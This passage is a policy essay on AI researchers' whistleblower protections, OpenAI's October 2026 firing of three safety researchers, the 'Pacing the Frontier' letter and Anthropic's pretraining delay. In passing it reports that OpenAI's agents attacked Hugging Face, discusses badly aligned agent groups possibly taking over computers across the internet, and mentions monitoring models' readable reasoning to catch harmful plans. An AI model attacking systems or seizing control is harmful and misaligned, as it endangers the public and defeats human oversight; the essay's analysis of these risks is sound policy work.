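New York's general whistleblower law would suit this employee better. Since 2022 it has protected people who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in one. The San Francisco researcher in the earlier example, whom a lab fired for declining to work on a training run, would have had a real claim if they had worked at the lab's New York office. But no court seems to have applied the law to AI research, and a judge might find the danger from an untrained model too speculative.

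Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of violations since August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may report directly to the authorities, and may go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities do not act in time. An employer that then penalises them must prove it had another reason.

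The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring such a risk may be a breach. Fewer dangers are therefore likely to count as lawful in Europe than in California. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it would help an OpenAI employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

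The US has no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, with support from both parties. It would protect workers who report violations of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would not have to show that anything illegal had happened. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature, and adds that the bill covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model.

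The bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, people who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then take their case to federal court, and could get their jobs back with double back pay. An employment contract could not take these rights away.

*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, two groups that work on AI whistleblowing and risk, recommends that Congress delete the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately. If the phrase stays, an employee might have to show both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly. Someone who warned the authorities before the company had decided what to do could lose on the second point.

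The bill went to a Senate committee, and BillTrack50 records no later step. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

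| Law | Protects a warning about lawful but dangerous work | Protects telling an outside evaluator | Protects refusing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | No | Only if the work would break the law |
| SB 53 | Only if the danger is catastrophic | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU directive | Only if the work defeats the purpose of EU law | Not normally | No |
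| Federal bill | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a safety researcher in California reports a training run to the attorney general and then refuses to work on it. SB 53 forbids the lab to punish the researcher for the report but doesn't protect the refusal. A lab that wanted to get rid of the researcher could assign work it expected them to refuse.

Congress has protected workers in other industries who refuse to do unsafe work. A 1982 federal law protects truck drivers who refuse to drive because they reasonably fear that an unsafe vehicle will seriously injure them or the public, provided they have asked the employer to fix it. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI, though people agree much less about what makes a model unsafe than about what makes a truck's brakes unsafe.

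### The dismissals of October 2026

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was letting some outsiders examine its work closely. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked two outside groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

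OpenAI fired all three researchers on or just before Thursday 1 October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that day, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also dates the firings to that Thursday. The researchers wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and OpenAI used the same words the next day (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Accounts of the case also mention 9 October, a date that comes from coverage of OpenAI's public reply, such as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

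OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites a Journal report that they had allegedly shared some of it with an outside group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI later told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not said publicly what the information was.

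The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In it, the leader strongly endorsed the recommendations the three had made when they left, including continued work with outside evaluators.

The researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different story:

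- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
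- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about concerns over OpenAI's new Astra model. They also say there were rumours inside the company that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and that nobody had ever raised the accusation with them.

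They had all warned publicly about AI in September. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no report linking these comments to the dismissals. The timing is consistent with the researchers' suspicion, but also with an ordinary investigation that happened to end three weeks later.

OpenAI says Korbak and Balesni broke its rules on handling information, and they say they followed the company's practice. Both accounts could be right if the written policy was stricter than what managers allowed, or if OpenAI tightened the rules during the investigation. To settle it, an outsider would need to see the dated rules, the messages, and how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish this evidence, such as employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit or the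 sensitivity of the information. But until someone independent has seen it, neither account should be treated as established.

### Would the law have protected them?

Whistleblower laws are mostly written for employees who take secrets to the authorities against their employer's wishes. Korbak was talking to METR, an evaluator his employer had invited in. If OpenAI did fire him for that, SB 53 would probably not help, because METR is not on its list of recipients. The federal bill has the same gap. The second and third demands of the *Right to Warn* letter both included an "independent organization", so the signatories had seen the need for such a channel two years earlier.

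Korbak and Balesni might have a claim if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, they would have to show that the warning contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters because an employer can nearly always name another reason. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible for anyone in her position to prove retaliation.

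Wang's position is weaker because opening an email is not a report of danger. She would have to show that OpenAI used her opening it as a pretext for retaliating against a legally protected report. Otherwise, if her employment was at will, she probably has no claim.

In September 2026 California also passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. Certification may make evaluators more trustworthy, but it does not by itself protect employees who speak to them.

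As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by the three over their dismissals appears to be public. They may have complained privately to an agency, and Californians generally have a year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's labour commissioner.

### Trust and dangerous information

Chan reported that OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying its staff could not do their work without "a high degree of trust". The argument has force because safety researchers may know how to get around a model's safeguards, how an attack worked or how to train a stronger system. A careless disclosure could help a hacker, and one about training methods could speed up the race by helping a rival catch up. If every employee could decide alone what to share, a lab might tell its safety staff less, which would make them worse at spotting danger.

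But the argument supports controlling where information goes more than it supports keeping all of it inside the company. American intelligence agencies have secrets at least as dangerous as an AI lab's, and since 1998 a federal law has let their employees take urgent concerns, including classified details, to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could do a similar job for AI labs, and would need only relevant information. METR's investigators, for instance, needed records of the break-in but not necessarily the design of OpenAI's next model. If Korbak or Balesni went beyond that limit, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint.

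The company would have a stronger case if it had set that limit clearly beforehand. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The three writers, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, treat this as the likely reason for all three dismissals, which goes further than the evidence allows. But even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers, staff who do not know what the researchers did wrong may avoid evaluators altogether. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff.

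The effect could be greatest on cooperation between labs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read it to catch a model planning something harmful. A lab that gives up this readable reasoning for a more capable model puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Balesni was trying to get companies to promise one another to keep it. Competition law may limit what companies can agree to, but they cannot reach even a lawful agreement if their researchers are afraid to talk to each other.

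## Resignations and the 2026 call for a slower pace

A researcher who is not allowed to share a lab's secrets can still say publicly that the lab is moving too fast, or resign. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the speed of development, and in September a researcher quit Anthropic in protest. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower industry and postponed the company's next big training run.

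### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count later reached 1,324, as the blogger Simon Willison noted. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

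The signatories wrote that society might need time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Nobody yet had the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated development, AI systems do much of the research that produces the next ones.

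Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparations, not a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) also found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the government's recent interventions. Anthropic had just suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of one of its models.

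The wording did not commit signatories to refuse any work, which helps to explain how chief executives could sign. A researcher at one lab therefore learned that many people at rival labs were worried, but not whether any of them would stop. In a Stag Hunt, knowing whether others will stop matters more. A conditional pledge could have provided that information. For example, each signatory might promise to refuse to work on a specified kind of training run once 500 others, spread over at least three labs, had promised the same. Until then nobody would be bound, and nobody would have to risk their job alone.

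### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September he announced his resignation on social media, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

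Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The shares began trading ten weeks after Coxon's announcement. People who leave a company normally give up their unvested shares, so the timing may have cost him a lot, but no figure appears to be public.

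Researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before, but this time two current senior employees of the company publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior Anthropic's employees were, the more they worried. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

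Hubinger's figure was not far outside the range of opinion in the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. His remark about the missing plan was more informative, because few outsiders could have known about it. The remark also made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

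### Should safety-minded staff leave?

A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that the labs' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. He wrote that for years he had believed whatever let him continue the work he loved, and suggested that people at the labs might be doing the same. He quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and so tried to make their part of it as safe as possible.

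People who left the labs could go to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in recruiting from the labs, but LawZero also answers the objection that people who leave have nowhere to do useful work. He conceded that staff at the labs have far more information and resources for making a difference than the public does.

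The best case for staying starts from that concession. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company can develop safety methods that others then copy. Someone who leaves no longer has a say in those choices. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated the argument with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company gets there first and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

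Those numbers describe a whole company, and one employee has a much smaller effect. Suppose a researcher's work raises the chance that the careful company wins by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is 0.1% of the 20-point difference, or 0.02 percentage points. If the same work also speeds up the race, and the lost time lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 points whoever wins, the two effects cancel out. Both are too small to measure, so a researcher can easily fall into the wishful thinking Bengio describes.

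Replaceability matters here too, but its effect depends on the job.

| Job at the lab | If the person is easy to replace | If the person is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | Leaving changes little | Leaving slows the lab somewhat |
| Making models safer | Leaving changes little at the lab, and frees the person for work elsewhere | Leaving may make the next model more dangerous, unless the lab waits for the missing safety work |

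Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people like Coxon, who worked on training, and least convincing for safety researchers with rare skills whose managers listen to them. A company could also replace a careful person with a careless one, but in training research this would probably do limited harm, since one person's caution rarely decides how fast a lab moves.

Hubinger and Marks showed that people who stay at a lab can also confirm what a departing colleague says. This works only if they are willing to speak. Anyone who stays could guard against wishful thinking by writing down now what would make them leave and giving the note to a friend outside the company. One such reason might be the lab training a stronger model after its own safety team had advised against it.

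### From an August pause to a November delay

OpenAI was the first leading lab to slow some of its work that summer. It announced a two-week pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the July letter had directly caused the training pauses at OpenAI and, soon afterwards, at Anthropic.

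OpenAI's pause has a simpler explanation than the letter. The company had found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing at that level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents' attack on Hugging Face had made the work more urgent. So the pause is better evidence that a company's own rule can have some effect than that the letter had any. It was also short, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

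Pachocki nevertheless wrote in early September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Five days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which took its title from the July letter and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

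Dario Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the speed of development, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others needed cooperation that competition law might not allow. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back.

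The second essay, on 30 November, outlined a possible law for the leading labs. It would have five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every leading lab.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones.
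- The government could block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take even without a law. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and would try a 14-day version of the waiting period (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models.

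Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Why six weeks may buy only three days

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put it at a median of two to three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive, but thought this slightly too low.

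The figure comes from the group's mathematical model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecasters use the model to estimate how much later a given capability would arrive if labs accepted some restriction. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the median is the middle one.

The result is small because the delay stops only pretraining, the first stage of the work, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models through those later stages. They can also look for better pretraining methods to use in January, so the next model may have a better design despite starting late.

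A rough calculation, much simpler than the forecasters' model, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the setback would be 21 days. The estimate depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much progress the lab can make without a new round of pretraining.

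The waiting period does more in these models, because a lab has to wait again with every new model.

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
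| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A lab can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker, and this limits the delays.

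In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures would gain nearly that much time. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little and the world needs many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement.

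Amodei defended the six-week delay as very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But if research continues so well during the delay that dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would, Anthropic probably also loses little of its lead. Investors did not seem worried, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One commenter on the announcement asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company might be able to find out.

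The delay could still be worthwhile because of how Anthropic uses the time. If better security prevents the theft of the next model, that benefit depends little on when the model is released. Moving 100 people to safety projects may also matter more than the six-week delay itself, provided they stay there.

### A limit that several labs could share

In November Pachocki proposed restricting pretraining for longer. He published a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower loss generally means a stronger model. Under his proposal, labs could each commit not to go below a common loss limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own chart. Labs rarely share such data. In *Measuring model capabilities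 for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks.

One problem is that pre-training loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. A company could also cheat, for example by making a model that never produces the letter Z, which would score infinitely badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read a lab's training methods and data to catch subtler ones. And if researchers kept discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, a lab that broke the limit could catch up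 very quickly. The three forecasters still support the idea as a first step.

The exchange has two advantages over the July letter. It gives each lab some information about the other's progress, which makes it a little harder for either to speed up in secret. It also defines "slower" with a number. A professional code could adopt the same number, and a researcher would then know which training runs to refuse.

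### Did the researchers cause any of this?

Curi describes a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence over their employers. Competition for them pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI had resisted regulation but then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees say they helped bring about the change. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

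OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said that as the public turned against AI, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it in their favour.

The cancelled donation is the best evidence for the researchers' influence, because no discovery about a model would explain it, though Brockman may have worried about voters as well as staff. The change on regulation is harder to attribute because it followed the Hugging Face attack, growing public hostility and employee protests, any of which could have caused it alone. If a lab whose researchers had kept quiet softened its position just as much, staff pressure was probably not the main cause.

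The companies also gave up little by making these concessions. A law on audits applies to competitors too, so a company that supports it loses none of its lead. Employees failed when they wanted their company to turn down business that rivals would take, as Google's staff did over the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that the scarcity of such researchers does not always protect them as individuals either.

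Anthropic's delay looks more like a concession that involved a modest sacrifice. It came as criticism grew among AI safety researchers whom the company had once counted as its closest allies. Amodei does not mention staff pressure as a reason, but the second essay explains why such criticism would matter to him. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. The story flatters Anthropic, but the mechanism is plausible, and it could work against Anthropic if safety-minded candidates started to prefer another employer.

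### Where the leverage comes from

The two sources of leverage that Belfield identified in 2020, a shared culture and scarce skills, have both changed since.

| Source of leverage | In 2020, according to Belfield | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Between 22,400 and 300,000 specialists worldwide, depending on the estimate | Extreme at the very top |
| Need for skilled staff | Labs could not continue with a skeleton crew | AI does part of the research |
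| Legal position | Few unions, and widespread confidentiality agreements | Much the same, though DeepMind's London staff may soon vote on a union |
| Willingness to act | 16% of AI workers in a small British survey had left a company over harmful products | Over 1,300 signed the letter, and a few resigned |
| Shared culture | Most attended the same conferences and published openly | Much work is secret, but the letter drew staff from rival labs |

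Belfield expected universities to train more specialists, which might weaken the specialists' bargaining position unless demand grew as quickly. Demand for the most sought-after researchers grew faster. He also warned that a larger community might be less united. The July letter suggests that researchers at competing labs can still agree on a statement, but many more people signed it than left their jobs.

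In an appendix, Belfield treats employees, managers and the government as three groups that must all agree before the status quo changes. This model fitted military AI in 2018, when leading labs did little weapons work and staff could try to keep it that way. Now that labs are racing to train stronger models as fast as they can, a slowdown is the change that needs all three groups to agree. Employees who want one must persuade their managers, or stop working in large enough numbers that the lab cannot continue without them.

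### When AI does more of the research

The second option gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the recent speed-up came mainly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen at Anthropic and other labs. He has a commercial interest in making Anthropic's AI sound capable, but he made this point to argue for slowing down.

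Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and AI doubles what each of them can do. If half of them walk out, the lab still advances as fast as it did before AI helped. A few years earlier, the same walkout would have left it at half that speed. So researchers who want the whole field to slow to a safe pace would now need far more people to join them.

Researchers' leverage over one employer lasts longer. Rival labs use AI as well, so a lab that lost half its researchers would still fall behind. The remaining staff may even become more valuable for a time, because somebody still has to decide which problems are worth working on. The departure of one person who directs hundreds of AI agents could disrupt a lot of research. But a company can more easily pay ten such people to stay than a thousand, which was Alex Turner's worry about a joint resignation at Google.

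Automation also reduces the number of people who could raise an alarm, because fewer employees will see what a lab is doing if AI agents run most experiments. People took Coxon's warning seriously because he had worked on training at two labs and colleagues could confirm what he wrote. The 60-to-90-day waiting period might help a little with both problems. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, during which the labs would still need researchers who can refuse.
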